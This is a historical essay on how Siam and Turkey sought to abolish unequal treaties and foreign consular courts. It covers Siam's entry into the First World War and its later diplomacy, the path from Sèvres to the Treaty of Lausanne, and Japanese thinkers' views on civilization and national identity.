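Korea cannot explain Japan's rise in rank in 1905, because Japan defeated Russia and renewed its alliance with Britain before it made Korea a protectorate. The victory and the alliance also made the powers willing to accept the protectorate. Taiwan is the only colony Japan took early enough to have helped. But Britain had agreed to revise its treaty with Japan before Japan held any part of the island, and in 1895 three of the powers showed that they did not yet accept Japan as an equal in dividing up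 China. Britain made the alliance of 1902 mainly to contain Russia. Lai dates Japan's full membership of international society to shortly after the war with China, when Japanese rule over Taiwan had barely begun.

Other countries' experience also suggests that colonies alone did not make a country a great power. The Netherlands, Portugal and Belgium all had large colonies but were not great powers, while Austria-Hungary was a great power with no overseas colonies. Okakura Tenshin, a Japanese art critic, complained after the war with Russia that Westerners had thought Japan uncivilized while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilized once it was killing thousands in Manchuria.

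Colonies may still have helped Japan keep its rank by giving it something to bargain with. Japan promised the United States, Britain and France that it would respect their empires, and it would have had less reason to respect them without an empire of its own.

In March 1919 crowds across Korea demanded independence, and Japanese police and troops killed hundreds of people by the official count and several thousand by Korean estimates. The Korean delegate Kim Kyu-sik had travelled to Paris to put Korea's case, but the peace conference would not hear him. In May the Allied leaders agreed that Japan should govern Germany's former islands in the North Pacific.

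## What did Siam gain by entering the First World War?

Siam won a place at the Paris peace conference by declaring war on Germany and Austria-Hungary on 22 July 1917. Two Siamese princes signed the conference's main treaty, while the Korean delegate could not get a hearing. King Vajiravudh also hoped that joining the Allies would persuade them to give up their privileges in Siam. The defeated powers lost theirs outright and the United States signed a new treaty in 1920, but Britain and France held out until 1925.

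### Three years of neutrality

Siam proclaimed its neutrality on 6 August 1914, citing the conventions on neutrality it had signed at The Hague in 1907. It had declared neutrality once before, in the Russo-Japanese War, when the foreign minister, Prince Devawongse, had no agreed rules to cite and adapted a British proclamation of 1897. Siam issued five more proclamations as other states joined the First World War. Chompupun (2021), in *Siam's Entry into International Society and "National Identification" in Modern Warfare (1782-1917)*, reads these proclamations as a display of statehood. By declaring itself neutral, Siam claimed the rights and duties of an independent state even though foreign consuls still tried cases in Bangkok.

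Neutrality also suited Siam's trade. German shipping lines dominated the routes from Bangkok to Singapore and Hong Kong, and when they stopped running in 1914, Siam's foreign trade collapsed for several weeks. Siam also relied on German engineers and equipment for its railways and telegraph, and did not see Germany as a colonial power in the region.

Siam's court was divided over the war, according to the historian Stefan Hell's article *Siam* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Princes Paribatra, Mahidol and Rangsit had studied in Germany and sympathized with it. Prince Chakrabongse, the heir presumptive and the country's senior army officer, and Prince Charoon, the minister in Paris, wanted to join the Allies. The king and Devawongse sympathized with Britain but preferred to stay neutral. Neutrality became harder to maintain in August 1915 because of a German plot to send disaffected Indians from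 Siam on an armed raid into British Burma.

### What the king expected

France wanted Siam in the war. According to The National Archives, which draws on British diplomatic and military files, the French minister in Bangkok suggested that Siam send troops to Europe and that France give up its extraterritorial jurisdiction in return. France also wanted more influence in Siam and Siam's consent to roads linking Bangkok with Battambang, which Siam had ceded in 1907. The British minister, Sir Herbert Dering, strongly disapproved. He thought the Allies should at most get Siam to protest against German breaches of the Hague conventions. Baker's 2019 review of Hell's later book, *Siam and World War I*, explains that Britain feared France would make the diplomatic gains.

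Chakrabongse and Charoon urged the king not to let British disapproval decide the matter. The American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917 helped their case by convincing the king that Germany would not win. On 28 May he told his ministers that a neutral Siam could at best keep what it had and might lose a great deal, since Britain and France could take over German assets and privileges in Siam. If Siam joined the Allies, its treaties with Germany would end, and the Allies might agree to amend their own treaties with Siam.

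The word "might" suggests that the king had no firm promise from Britain or France. In its printed appeal to the Allies after the war, *Siam's Case for Revision of Obsolete Treaty Obligations*, Siam declared that it had joined unconditionally and could have driven a bargain but did not. A government that held a written pledge would surely have cited it there. Siam also claimed in the appeal that it had acted without any self-interest, but the king's speech to his ministers contradicts this.

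The king had other reasons for entering the war. Junior officers had plotted against him in 1912, and Hell argues that a war gave the royal elite a cause to rally the country around. Ruth's *Siam and World War I* (2018), another review of Hell's book, stresses anger at German submarine attacks on civilian ships, one of which killed two Siamese princes. The king also enjoyed the military side of the war. For the declaration he dressed as Naresuan, a sixteenth-century warrior king, and had his portrait painted.

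At daybreak on 22 July, Siamese forces put some 320 Germans and Austro-Hungarians under guard and seized nine German steamers that had sheltered near Bangkok since 1914. The government closed German firms, which delighted their British competitors. Under British pressure, it deported the prisoners to India in February 1918. It hired out the seven largest ships to the Allies for fifteen shillings a ton each month, a rate it described in its printed appeal as almost a gift, and kept the other two.

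### The expeditionary force

Charoon argued that Siam should go further and "make a bit of a show", because the peace conference would listen more closely to a country that had made sacrifices. Officials discussed sending 40,000 men, then settled for a small force of volunteers. French diplomats had suggested drivers and airmen, whom France could train.

Hell puts the planned force at 414 airmen and mechanics and 870 men in a motor transport corps, and says that nearly 1,230 men sailed in June 1918. Baker gives a total of 1,295. They reached Marseilles on 30 July, about fifteen weeks before the armistice. The motor corps began carrying supplies behind the front in Champagne in October, but the airmen were still training when the war ended. Enemy fire killed none of the men. Hell counts nineteen deaths, about half from influenza and the rest in accidents, while Baker counts ten casualties,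 mostly from influenza.

The Siamese had come to show that they were the equals of Europeans, but the French did not always treat them that way. Officials at Marseilles briefly mistook them for colonial troops from Indochina. French liaison officers, who were supposed to advise the Siamese commanders, began giving orders to the Siamese troops. The dispute became so bad that King Vajiravudh considered calling the force home. After the armistice, the French foreign ministry tried to make amends by having the motor corps join the occupation of Germany, where it served until July 1919. Vajiravudh called the day his troops entered Germany the proudest of his life.

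Ruth observes that Siam's leaders, in defending their own status, came close to repeating French attitudes towards other Asians. They refused to let their men travel on ships with Vietnamese and Chinese labourers. Charoon wanted Siamese interpreters to hold officers' rank so that the French would stop confusing them with "Annamites", a colonial name for the Vietnamese. But after seeing Vietnamese labourers in France, Corporal Khlueb Keson wrote home about the misery of being a colony and the need to protect Siam from the same fate.

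### The case in Paris

The Treaty of Versailles, which Charoon and Prince Traidos signed on 28 June 1919, made Germany give up all its treaty privileges in Siam. Austria also lost its privileges. These were the only foreign rights that the war itself ended. The privileges had covered a few hundred people, but Germans had been among Siam's most important traders, and German consuls could no longer claim jurisdiction over any who returned.

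Siam's talks with its allies had started before the conference. At the end of 1918 France told its minister in Bangkok, Gaston Kahn, to negotiate a treaty like the British one of 1909, which kept European advisers on the bench. The American adviser Eldon James was unimpressed. France had already given up most of its jurisdiction over its Asian subjects, and he calculated that the new treaty would bring only 225 Frenchmen under Siamese jurisdiction. In return, French citizens would gain the right to live and own property throughout the country, leaving Siam with little to offer in exchange for tariff autonomy.

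Charoon, who led the delegation in Paris, wanted more than the treaty of 1909. Oblas, in *A Very Small Part of World Affairs*, reconstructs what followed from the files of the Thai foreign ministry. On 22 February 1919 Charoon and two colleagues sent the British delegation a memorandum and a draft treaty, and they gave the proposal to the French and Americans as well. They argued as follows:

1. Siam had accepted consular courts in the 1850s because its customs differed greatly from Europe's and few foreigners lived there. Since then it had reformed its law, and its judges had Western training.
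2. The system obstructed ordinary government. Health regulations waited on foreign consent, consular courts were scarce, and their laws did not fit local conditions.
3. Experience showed that foreigners were safe in Siamese courts, since consuls rarely used their right of evocation, which let them move a case to their own court.
4. Siam had entered the war before anyone knew who would win, and had lost trade and sent troops. A state that had acted independently in wartime should have full sovereignty in peace.

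The printed appeal also argued that the powers could now act together. Most-favoured-nation clauses had made each power wait for the rest, but they were now all meeting in one city. They had also just drafted a covenant for the League of Nations that provided for reconsidering treaties that had become "inapplicable".

In March Charoon boasted that Siam was "the only country at the Peace Conference that has asked for nothing". He presumably meant no territory or money.

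A British delegate assured the Siamese that Britain would grant tariff autonomy, and asked for exclusive rights for British companies to prospect for oil. But the question then went to the Foreign Office in London, where Charoon's colleague Phya Bibadh could not get a meeting with Lord Curzon, its acting head. Phya Bibadh reported that Siam was "quite out of the minds" of the English. A British memorandum, which Baker quotes, described Siam as "but one generation or so removed from semi-barbarism". On 30 October 1919 the Foreign Office refused to negotiate, saying that Britain had already conceded more than any other power and would not go further until the others had signed treaties like that of 1909.

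France would not discuss the treaties at the conference either. Kahn, who had learned in March that Charoon was seeking better terms behind his back, broke off his talks in Bangkok and went home. By December he was telling Charoon that France would not revise its commercial treaty until Britain or the United States did. His new draft on jurisdiction was worse for Siam than the one it had passed over, because it required two foreign judges on the Supreme Court and set no date for the end of foreign interference. Devawongse still blamed Charoon for this in 1923.

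US Secretary of State Robert Lansing said the treaties had nothing to do with the peace, but sent Siam's proposal to Washington. On 16 May President Woodrow Wilson received the delegation. He expressed great sympathy, asked for more information and said Siam could, if necessary, take the question to the League.

The conference had not solved the problem as Siam had hoped, because Britain and France each wanted other powers to move first. In September Siam's senior diplomats met in Paris to plan separate negotiations. They would ask each power to accept most-favoured-nation treatment, under which its citizens would keep only the privileges that citizens of other powers still had. If Britain refused, they had four fallback offers that would keep European advisers in the courts for a limited time. They also decided that any ceiling on import duties should be temporary and appear in an exchange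 of letters instead of the treaty.

### The American treaty of 1920

The United States had almost agreed to a new treaty with Siam before either country entered the war. In 1914 American officials told the adviser Jens Westengard that Siam would have to wait for a settlement with Turkey, which had just tried to end its own capitulations without the powers' consent. Westengard asked why a country that obeyed the law should suffer for one that broke it. By April 1916 the State Department had a final draft that gave up consular jurisdiction and control of the tariff, subject to most-favoured-nation treatment. Negotiators still had to agree on an article on religious tolerance when the American declaration of war stopped the talks.

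Talks resumed in Washington in 1920 and produced a treaty and protocol dated 16 December (Office of the Historian, *Treaty and protocol between the United States and Siam*). The American consular court closed, but consuls kept the right of evocation until five years after Siam put its last law code into force. The promise of tariff autonomy had no practical effect for several years because it depended on the other treaty powers.

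Devawongse disliked the American right of evocation because it was broader and would last longer than the one Britain had kept in 1909. He feared that Britain would refuse to negotiate once it saw these terms, and Charoon, James and two other diplomats had to persuade him to accept them. Charoon had pressed the Siamese negotiators in Washington to insist on a time limit, so the right would at least expire. In practice it did little harm. When Siam asked the United States in 1936 to end the right, it described it as "theoretical and unused" in a note that the Office of the Historian reproduces.

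Devawongse was wrong to think the American terms would put Britain off. In 1925 Sayre used them to win over the British.

### A founding member of the League

Siam became a founding member of the League of Nations, which Vajiravudh called "a matter of satisfaction and pride". Siam already had a form of legal membership because it had attended both Hague conferences. The League gave it a regular place, with a vote in the Assembly equal to Britain's or France's. Siam still wasn't a great power, and unlike Japan, it had no permanent seat on the League's council.

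League membership changed Siam's policies more than its treaties. Siam mostly stayed out of the League's disputes over war and security, as Hell explains in Bangkok Post's *Siam on the world stage* (2019), but it took part in technical work on public health, human trafficking and opium. Hell finds that this work had a marked effect on social policy at home. Opium was a sensitive subject because its licensed sale brought in about a quarter of state revenue, and the treaties limited the import duties that might have replaced that income. Wilson had offered the League as a last resort for treaty revision, but Siam obtained revision by negotiating with each power separately.

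### Did the war win treaty revision?

Hell calls Siam's part in the war a key step towards abolishing the unequal treaties, and Ruth judges that the gamble succeeded. Oblas thinks it mattered less. He accepts that the war probably brought the Americans back to negotiations sooner, but they were well disposed before Siam joined, and their own entry into the war had interrupted the treaty negotiations. He lists more important reasons for the later success, including the precedent of the American treaty, French interest in other concessions and Sayre's personal diplomacy.

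Oblas also doubts that Siam entered the war to abolish the old treaties. As late as December 1918, Devawongse was preparing a treaty with France along the lines of 1909, and Siam's minister in London had done nothing to win British support for revision. Prince Wan Waithayakon, who had been with the delegation in Paris, told the journal's editor in 1971 that the king alone had decided on war, for the sake of Siam's international position and not for an advantage in treaty talks. The record of the king's May 1917 speech is better evidence than a recollection more than fifty years later. In the speech he did mention revision, but only as something the Allies might grant, and he devoted at least as much of his argument to the danger of remaining neutral.

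Britain and France fit Hell's view least well. They gave Siam nothing for its war service in 1919 or 1920, and in 1925 they still demanded evocation and, in Britain's case, a ceiling on some duties. Vikrom Koompirochana, in a thesis on British policy, calls the British treaties of 1925 the most significant of all because they set a definite time for Siam to regain full control of its courts and tariff. Sayre won them mainly by offering safeguards rather than appealing to gratitude.

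The war may have helped Siam indirectly by bringing its leading diplomats together in Paris, where they agreed to seek control of the tariff as well as the courts and worked out what they could concede. The temporary limit on duties that Britain accepted in 1925 closely resembled the one they had planned there in September 1919.

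## How did Turkey win at Lausanne what the Ottoman Empire had been refused?

Turkey freed itself from the capitulations in July 1923, two years before Siam reached its settlement with Britain and France. Siam had asked its wartime allies for new treaties. The Turks had lost a war against those powers, then fought on until the Allies abandoned a peace treaty that would have restored the consular courts. The Ottoman government had earlier tried to end the capitulations by bargaining with one power in 1912 and by cancelling them outright in 1914.

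### Italy's promise and the cancellation of 1914

In October 1912 the Ottoman Empire gave up Libya to Italy and received promises in return. In Article VIII of the *Treaty of Peace Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), Italy acknowledged that the Porte had good reason to want international law to replace the capitulations, and offered its "full and sincere support". Italy also agreed that the Porte could set its own customs duties once other powers had signed similar treaties, and could meanwhile raise them from 11 to 15 percent if the higher rate applied to everyone's goods. The Italian post offices in the empire would close only when the other foreign ones did. Italy's promises therefore depended on the other powers' consent, much as the most-favoured-nation clauses had made each power wait for the others in Japan and Siam.

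The outbreak of war in Europe divided the powers. The Porte signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August 1914. *Amerikan Diplomatik Belgelerine Göre Osmanlı Devleti'nin Kapitülasyonları Kaldırması* (Ak, 2026), a study of American diplomatic papers, reports that on 6 August the grand vizier, Said Halim Pasha, asked for German help in ending the capitulations as one of his conditions for letting two German warships through the Dardanelles. On 9 September the Porte notified the embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October. It argued that the sultans had granted the privileges voluntarily, that foreigners escaped taxes which Ottoman subjects paid, and that the war had made reform impossible without the lost revenue.

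The German and Austro-Hungarian ambassadors joined those of Britain, France, Russia and Italy in a note protesting that the capitulations rested on agreements between states, so neither side could end them alone. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador, thought the note too weak to have any effect and sent his own protest. He advised Washington to resist the change in the courts but not the change in customs duties. Enver Pasha, the war minister, had offered to put American judges in Turkish courts, but Morgenthau rejected the idea as impractical. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), a note of 16 September, denied that the Porte had any right to cancel the capitulations.

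None of the powers did more than protest. According to Ak, Morgenthau reported that Ottoman officials had chosen a time when the powers could not combine against them. On 1 October the Porte closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duties, and Morgenthau telegraphed that evening that this had happened "without any incident" (Morgenthau 1914, *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State*). Two weeks later he reported that the government was only then working out how to treat foreigners. The interior minister had ordered officials not to arrest any foreigner until he and the justice minister had considered the case.

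The Porte may have had a better offer from Britain, France and Russia. Ak quotes a telegram from the American ambassador in Berlin, according to which the three governments were ready to accept the abolition of the capitulations if the Ottomans stayed neutral. The Porte supposedly answered that its neutrality was not for sale. This is weak evidence, because the German foreign ministry supplied the story while trying to refute rumours that Germany had instigated the abolition. But the Turkish historian Yusuf Hikmet Bayur also thought the three governments were reluctantly willing. Ottoman warships shelled Russian ports on 29 October, and the empire entered the war on Germany's side. Germany accepted the end of the capitulations in treaties of 1917.

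Ak, drawing on Lucius Thayer's *The Capitulations of the Ottoman Empire and the Question of their Abrogation* (1923), lists four legal arguments for the cancellation:

- The sultans had granted the capitulations unilaterally.
- Circumstances had fundamentally changed.
- War ended treaties.
- International law could not make such a system binding.

The claim that the privileges were unilateral grants was hard to sustain, because the sultan had confirmed British privileges "now and for ever" in 1838. The argument that war had ended the privileges was stronger against Britain and France, but it did not apply to the United States, which never declared war on the empire.

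### The Treaty of Sèvres

After the armistice of October 1918, Allied troops occupied Constantinople and the consular courts reopened. On 10 August 1920 the sultan's delegates signed a peace treaty at Sèvres under which the empire lost its Arab provinces. Greece received eastern Thrace almost as far as Constantinople and took over the administration of Smyrna (now İzmir), whose local parliament could ask to join Greece after five years. The treaty also recognized an independent Armenia in the east, whose border President Wilson would draw, and offered the Kurdish districts autonomy and possibly independence.

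The Turkish state that remained would have had little control over its own money. The finance minister would have had to submit each budget to a commission of British, French and Italian members, and parliament could not have amended it without their approval.

The Treaty of Sèvres restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied states that had not had them before the war. These included Japan, which had never persuaded the Porte to give it the privileges that Western states enjoyed. Japan would therefore have gained consular courts in Turkey twenty-one years after the foreign courts in Japan closed. It would also have joined Britain, France and Italy on a commission to design a court system that might replace the consular courts. The commission had to consult the Turkish government but did not need its consent.

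### The war of 1919–22

The sultan's government signed the treaty but could not carry it out, because by then a rival government controlled most of Anatolia. In May 1919 a Greek army landed at Smyrna with Allied approval. Days later the Ottoman general Mustafa Kemal arrived in Anatolia and began organizing resistance. In January 1920 the last Ottoman parliament adopted the movement's programme, the National Pact, which rejected any restriction on the country's judicial and financial independence. In April the nationalists opened their own parliament, the Grand National Assembly, in Ankara.

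The Turkish nationalists dealt with their opponents one at a time. They defeated the new Armenian republic in the autumn of 1920. In March 1921 they signed a treaty with Soviet Russia that declared the capitulations void. That October France agreed to withdraw from southern Anatolia and settled the border with its territory in Syria. Italy also pulled its troops out. This left the Greek army, which had British diplomatic support but no British troops fighting beside it. Kemal stopped its advance in September 1921, and a year later he drove it back to Smyrna, where fire destroyed the Greek and Armenian quarters.

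Kemal's troops then approached the British garrison at Chanak, on the Asian side of the Dardanelles. France and Italy withdrew their contingents, and when the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, appealed to the Dominions for troops, only New Zealand and Newfoundland promised them. The cabinet drafted an ultimatum, but the British commander there never delivered it. According to *Curzon's comeuppance* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, the crisis led Conservative backbenchers to revolt and bring down Lloyd George's coalition.

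Few British voters wanted another war four years after the last one, and France and Italy had already made their own arrangements with Ankara. Once the Greeks had lost, the Allies had no other army to rely on. In an armistice signed at Mudania on 11 October 1922, they agreed that Turkey would recover eastern Thrace without a fight, and called a conference to replace the Treaty of Sèvres.

### Foreign judges and the quarrel at Lausanne

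The conference opened in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 20 November 1922. *Treaty of Lausanne* (2018) lists delegations from Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Romania, Serbia, Greece and Turkey, with the Americans as observers. The Allies had drafted the treaty with Germany among themselves and then presented it for signature, but at Lausanne Turkey negotiated every clause. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, dominated the sessions. The Turkish delegate was İsmet Pasha, a general who had won battles against the Greeks and had little experience of diplomacy. *Lausanne, Treaty of (1923)*, an encyclopedia article, describes him reading out long prepared statements, contesting minor points, waiting for instructions from Ankara and pretending to be deaf. He was hard of hearing, though he may have used this to his advantage.

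The Allies accepted early on that the capitulations would end, but they disagreed with İsmet about what should replace them. Curzon and his colleagues wanted foreign judges to take part in cases involving foreigners for a transitional period, while İsmet refused to have any foreign judges. According to *Defective Justice System*, a press cable of 28 December, he told the conference that Turkey's courts were equal to any in the world and that the Allied proposal for an international court was worse than the old capitulations. Curzon called it the most uncompromising speech of the conference so far. The American delegate Joseph Grew recalled Curzon comparing İsmet to a music box that played only one tune, sovereignty.

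The American observer Richard Child supported the Allies. In a statement printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Special Mission at Lausanne to the Secretary of State*, he argued that Turkey could not set aside treaty rights by itself, and that a sovereign state had to guard its obligations as carefully as its rights. He also said that it was not enough for the Turkish government to believe its courts gave foreigners security of person and property, because "foreigners themselves must feel that it exists". Turkey could not meet this test alone, since the people who benefited from the old courts would decide whether the new ones were good enough.

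The British residents of Constantinople would be hard to satisfy. Their printed memorandum, *The Capitulations*, argued that Turkish law, because it was based on Islam, could not give them justice in marriage, divorce or inheritance, and that they needed protection against unjust arrest and taxation. They had some evidence from the reign of Abdülhamid II, when, they recalled, powerful officials extorted money and banished people without trial, and ordinary Turks had no remedy either. But the Turks had since overthrown him, and these events were at least fourteen years old.

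The Allies then changed the wording of their proposals more than the substance. One draft convention on the courts, described in a U.S. State Department telegram, referred to "contracting powers" instead of "Allied Powers". This made it look less like a victor's demand and would have let other countries join.

By the end of January 1923 Curzon had lost patience, and he presented a complete draft treaty and announced that he was leaving. İsmet refused to sign, and the conference broke up on 4 February. *Turks Obdurate* blamed the capitulations, while another newspaper report, *Lausanne Conference*, quoted İsmet telling Turkish journalists that he had refused because the financial clauses would have restored economic capitulations and enslaved the country. The second report also said that the French and Italians were angrier than the British, because finance and the capitulations affected them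 more. French investors held the largest share of the Ottoman debt. Britain cared most about the Straits and the oil-bearing province of Mosul, where it was already close to getting what it wanted. Both disputes probably mattered, but Curzon's willingness to leave is easier to understand if the remaining disagreements mainly concerned France and Italy.

İsmet faced criticism at home too. Milestone Documents' *Treaty of Lausanne* describes a secret debate of about two weeks in the Ankara assembly, where members accused him of exceeding his instructions, above all on territory. In March the government sent the Allies its own draft of about a hundred pages. The Allies at first wanted many changes, but softened their reply to restart the talks. Negotiations resumed on 23 April, with Sir Horace Rumbold in Curzon's place.

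The Turks now proposed wording that, in the Allies' view, would date the end of the capitulations from September 1914. *Lausanne*, a report of 28 April, says the Allies feared this would let Turkey claim years of unpaid taxes from foreign companies and annul the judgments of the consular courts that had reopened in 1918. Grew insisted that the United States had never accepted the 1914 cancellation. In early May, according to *A Complete Deadlock*, İsmet refused even to discuss a new Allied draft on the courts, though Rumbold called the draft very conciliatory.

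### What the Allies accepted

Seven Allied states signed the treaty with Turkey on 24 July 1923, with Ochiai Kentarō, Japan's ambassador in Rome, signing for Japan. In Article 28 of the *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1923), each state accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect". The article gives no date, so the Turks could read it as confirming their abolition of the Capitulations in 1914, while the Allies could read it as a new concession.

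Turkey did not have to accept foreign judges. In a separate declaration, it promised to employ European legal counsellors for at least five years. It would choose them from a list drawn up by the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, and only from countries that had stayed neutral in the war. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the *Declaration Relating to the Administration of Justice* makes them Turkish officials, based in Constantinople and Smyrna, who reported to the minister of justice. They could observe trials "without interfering", receive complaints and help draft laws. Turkish officials had to tell them about arrests and house searches, but only afterwards.

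Siam had accepted much tighter supervision than Turkey did. European advisers could overrule Siamese judges and consuls could remove cases from Siamese courts, while Turkey's counsellors had neither power.

Like the sultan's reform edict of 1856, the declaration was formally a voluntary act. It opens by stating that Turkey could protect foreigners without outside interference. But the edict had gone into the peace treaty, while only the Turkish delegates signed the 1923 declaration, which expired after five years.

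Turkey made other concessions with time limits:

- **Family matters.** Under a convention on residence, which was to last seven years, disputes over marriage, divorce and inheritance between non-Muslim foreigners went to courts in their home countries. This met the British residents' main objection to Turkish law without leaving a consular court on Turkish soil.
- **Tariffs.** For five years Turkey had to keep the import duties of 1916, multiplied to allow for the fall in its currency. The Ottoman government had set these duties itself after cancelling the capitulations, so Turkey was at least bound to a tariff of its own making. The limit ended in 1929.
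- **The Straits.** Turkey could not fortify the shores of the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, and ships of all nations could pass through under the eye of an international commission. Britain, France, Italy and Japan undertook to defend this arrangement by whatever means the League of Nations decided. Unlike the tariff limit, it had no early end date, and lasted until a new convention in 1936.

The Allies gave up the financial commission and any claim to reparations. Under a protocol reproduced by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they also had to evacuate their troops from Constantinople within six weeks of learning that Ankara had ratified the treaty. The protocol reserved trade between Turkish ports for Turkish ships and returned the battlecruiser *Yavuz Sultan Selim*, one of the two warships that had come from Germany in 1914. The assembly ratified the treaty in August, and the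 last Allied troops left in early October.

| | Sèvres, 1920 | Lausanne, 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign courts | Restored, and extended to more Allied states | Abolished |
| State finances | Allied commission controlled the budget | No foreign control of the budget |
| Smyrna and eastern Thrace | Greek administration or rule | Turkish |
| The Straits | Demilitarized, under an international commission | Demilitarized, under a commission with a Turkish president |
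| Eastern Anatolia | Independent Armenia and Kurdish autonomy | Turkish |
| Arab provinces | Lost | Lost |

Turkey won Article 28, which abolished the capitulations, because it had defeated Greece and its army held the territory in question. The Allies could restore their courts only by starting another war or staying in Constantinople indefinitely. It also helped that Germany, Austria and Russia, three of the six powers that had protested in 1914, no longer claimed the privileges. İsmet's case against the capitulations was much the same as Ali Pasha's at the Paris congress in 1856, but Ali Pasha had depended on British and French guarantees. Turkish courts had not changed enough since 1914 to explain the different result. Japan, by contrast, had won its revised treaty before its victory over China.

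### Who paid for the settlement

In return for what it won at Lausanne, Turkey recognized the loss of the Arab provinces and Britain's annexation of Cyprus, and gave up its remaining claims to Egypt and Libya. The two sides left Mosul to later talks and then to the League, which in 1925 awarded it to Iraq, then under British control.

The people harmed most had no say in the treaty. On 30 January 1923 Greece and Turkey signed a convention that made the exchange of Turkish citizens of the Greek Orthodox religion and Greek citizens of the Muslim religion compulsory. Because religion decided who had to go, Turkish-speaking Christians went to Greece and Greek-speaking Muslims went to Turkey. The convention exempted only the Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of western Thrace.

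About 1.2 million Orthodox Christians lost their homes in Turkey. Most had already fled during the war, and the exchange convention prevented them from returning. More than 350,000 Muslims had to leave Greece. Curzon called the exchange "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution", but he accepted it. Its supporters, including the Norwegian relief organizer Fridtjof Nansen, argued that the refugees could not safely go back and that Greece needed the Muslims' land and houses for them. That argument was reasonable for people who had already fled, but weaker for uprooting those who were still at home.

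The Treaty of Lausanne does not mention Armenia. In 1915 and 1916 the Ottoman government had deported and massacred its Armenian subjects, killing perhaps a million people in what most historians call a genocide. At Sèvres the Allies had promised the survivors a state. At Lausanne Curzon asked for an Armenian national home inside Turkey, İsmet refused, and the Allies dropped the matter. An amnesty for offences connected with the political events of 1914–22 in effect protected those responsible for the killings. Qatar Digital Library's *Lausanne's Legacy* notes that the conference invited no Armenian or Kurdish delegation and excluded the Syrians and Palestinians who tried to attend.

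The Kurds lost the autonomy they had been offered in 1920. The treaty's main minority clauses protected non-Muslims, which left out most Kurds. Article 39 forbade restrictions on any Turkish citizen's use of any language in private life, trade, the press and public meetings, but within a few years the Turkish government was suppressing Kurdish schools and publications, and the Allies did not intervene. The Allies had argued for eight months over the rights of a few thousand merchants but had given up on the Armenians and Kurds much sooner.

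### The codes of 1926

Turkey replaced its old laws only after the powers had recognized its sovereignty. In 1924 the assembly closed the religious courts and abolished the caliphate, the sultans' claim to lead the world's Muslims. In February 1926 it adopted a civil code translated almost whole from the Swiss one. That October the code replaced the Mecelle, the Tanzimat code drawn from Islamic law. The new code banned polygamy and gave women equal rights to divorce and inheritance. A penal code based on Italy's followed the same year.

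Japan and Siam had to bring their codes into force before foreign governments fully surrendered their privileges. The Treaty of Lausanne set no such condition, so Turkey's new codes cannot explain the end of the capitulations. Lausanne may still have given Turkey a reason to hurry its legal reforms, because Turkey's declaration on justice there committed it to studying reforms. The treaty also let non-Muslim communities settle family matters by their own customs, but the government wanted one law for everyone. Under official pressure, Jewish, Armenian and Greek representatives gave up this right as the government prepared the new code.

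The new laws did not persuade everyone abroad. The United States had signed its own treaty with Turkey in August 1923. The Council on Turkish-American Relations (1926) published a pamphlet urging ratification, which included an article by the American high commissioner on why Americans in Turkey wanted it. The Senate rejected the treaty in January 1927, three months after the Swiss-based code took effect. The two governments restored diplomatic relations a month later by an exchange of notes.

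## Did the states that sought recognition remain themselves?

The Grand National Assembly in Ankara abolished the sultanate on 1 November 1922, less than nine months before the European powers agreed to give up their courts in the country. Ottoman ministers had been asking them to do so since 1856. Siam's kings began the effort to regain jurisdiction, but the government that completed it had ended their absolute rule. Japan kept its imperial house but acquired new laws, new schools and a new capital. Long before the powers gave way, writers in all three countries were arguing about how much a state could change and still be the state that had sought recognition.

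### Fukuzawa, Sōseki and Okakura

Fukuzawa Yukichi, who later called Japan's war with China one between civilization and barbarism, gave his main answer in *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875). He ranked Europe and the United States as civilized; Turkey, China and Japan as semi-developed; and Africa and Australia as primitive. European lawyers used much the same grades. Fukuzawa accepted that the ranking was true but thought it could change, and he used Europe as the standard of civilization only because he knew of no better one.

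*A Perspective for Japan* (Seifert, 2021) quotes Fukuzawa at length to show that he made national independence the goal and civilization the means. This matters because if civilization were the goal, a foreign ruler could claim to supply it. Fukuzawa pointed to India, where the law let Indians compete for government posts, but the examinations were held in London, in English, with an age limit that few Indians could meet.

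Fukuzawa mocked the idea that a Western haircut or a meat dinner made a man civilized. He wanted the Japanese to acquire Europe's "spirit of civilization," including the habit of thinking for themselves about public affairs, before adopting its outward forms. Without an independent spirit, he wrote, even very refined imports would not make a Japanese civilization. He complained that Japan had a government but no nation, since most people only watched politics.

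In *Western Civilization as Our Goal*, a chapter of the book, Fukuzawa also wrote that the only duty of the Japanese was to preserve their national polity (*kokutai*), which he tied to keeping their sovereignty. He thought the imperial line was easy to preserve, but that its glory would vanish if the polity was weak. The chapter suggests that he considered the national polity essential to the country's existence, though Seifert concludes the opposite. Fukuzawa was willing to change the form of government, so long as the Japanese governed themselves.

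The novelist Natsume Sōseki was less hopeful. In August 1911, a month after Japan gained tariff autonomy, he lectured in Wakayama on the civilization of modern Japan. He described civilization as the way human energy finds expression. People invent things to save energy, and they look for pleasures to spend it on. *「西洋」のおみやげ* ("Souvenirs of 'the West'"), a Japanese study of his lectures, highlights his argument that civilization does not reduce the pain of living because neither wish is ever satisfied.

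Sōseki thought Japan had an additional problem because it had changed under outside pressure since the 1850s, while change in the West had come mostly from within. The Japanese were hurrying through stages that had taken Europe far longer, and he compared them to diners who lose their plates before they have tasted the food. He thought anyone who tried to absorb it all properly would have a nervous breakdown, and everyone else would skim the surface. He offered no cure beyond changing as naturally as possible, and he scorned people who boasted that the war with Russia had made Japan a first-class country.

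Japanese scholars disagree about how much Sōseki was rejecting. Another chapter of the same study, *文明観と擬似植民地的恐怖* ("Views of Civilization and Quasi-Colonial Fear"), argues that he approved of civilization and objected only to change driven from outside. His private notes support this, since he wrote in them that only inferior races, with no need to compete with foreigners, let themselves evolve without a plan. In *Natsume Souseki and the Dialectic of Civilisations*, Fujino (2023) warns against reading Sōseki as a modernizer who had a proper kind of civilization in mind. Fujino starts from a 1901 diary entry in which Sōseki wrote that Japan was said to have woken thirty years earlier, but had jumped out of bed at the sound of a fire bell. The 1911 lecture fits Fujino's reading better, since Sōseki described no better civilization that Japan could have had.

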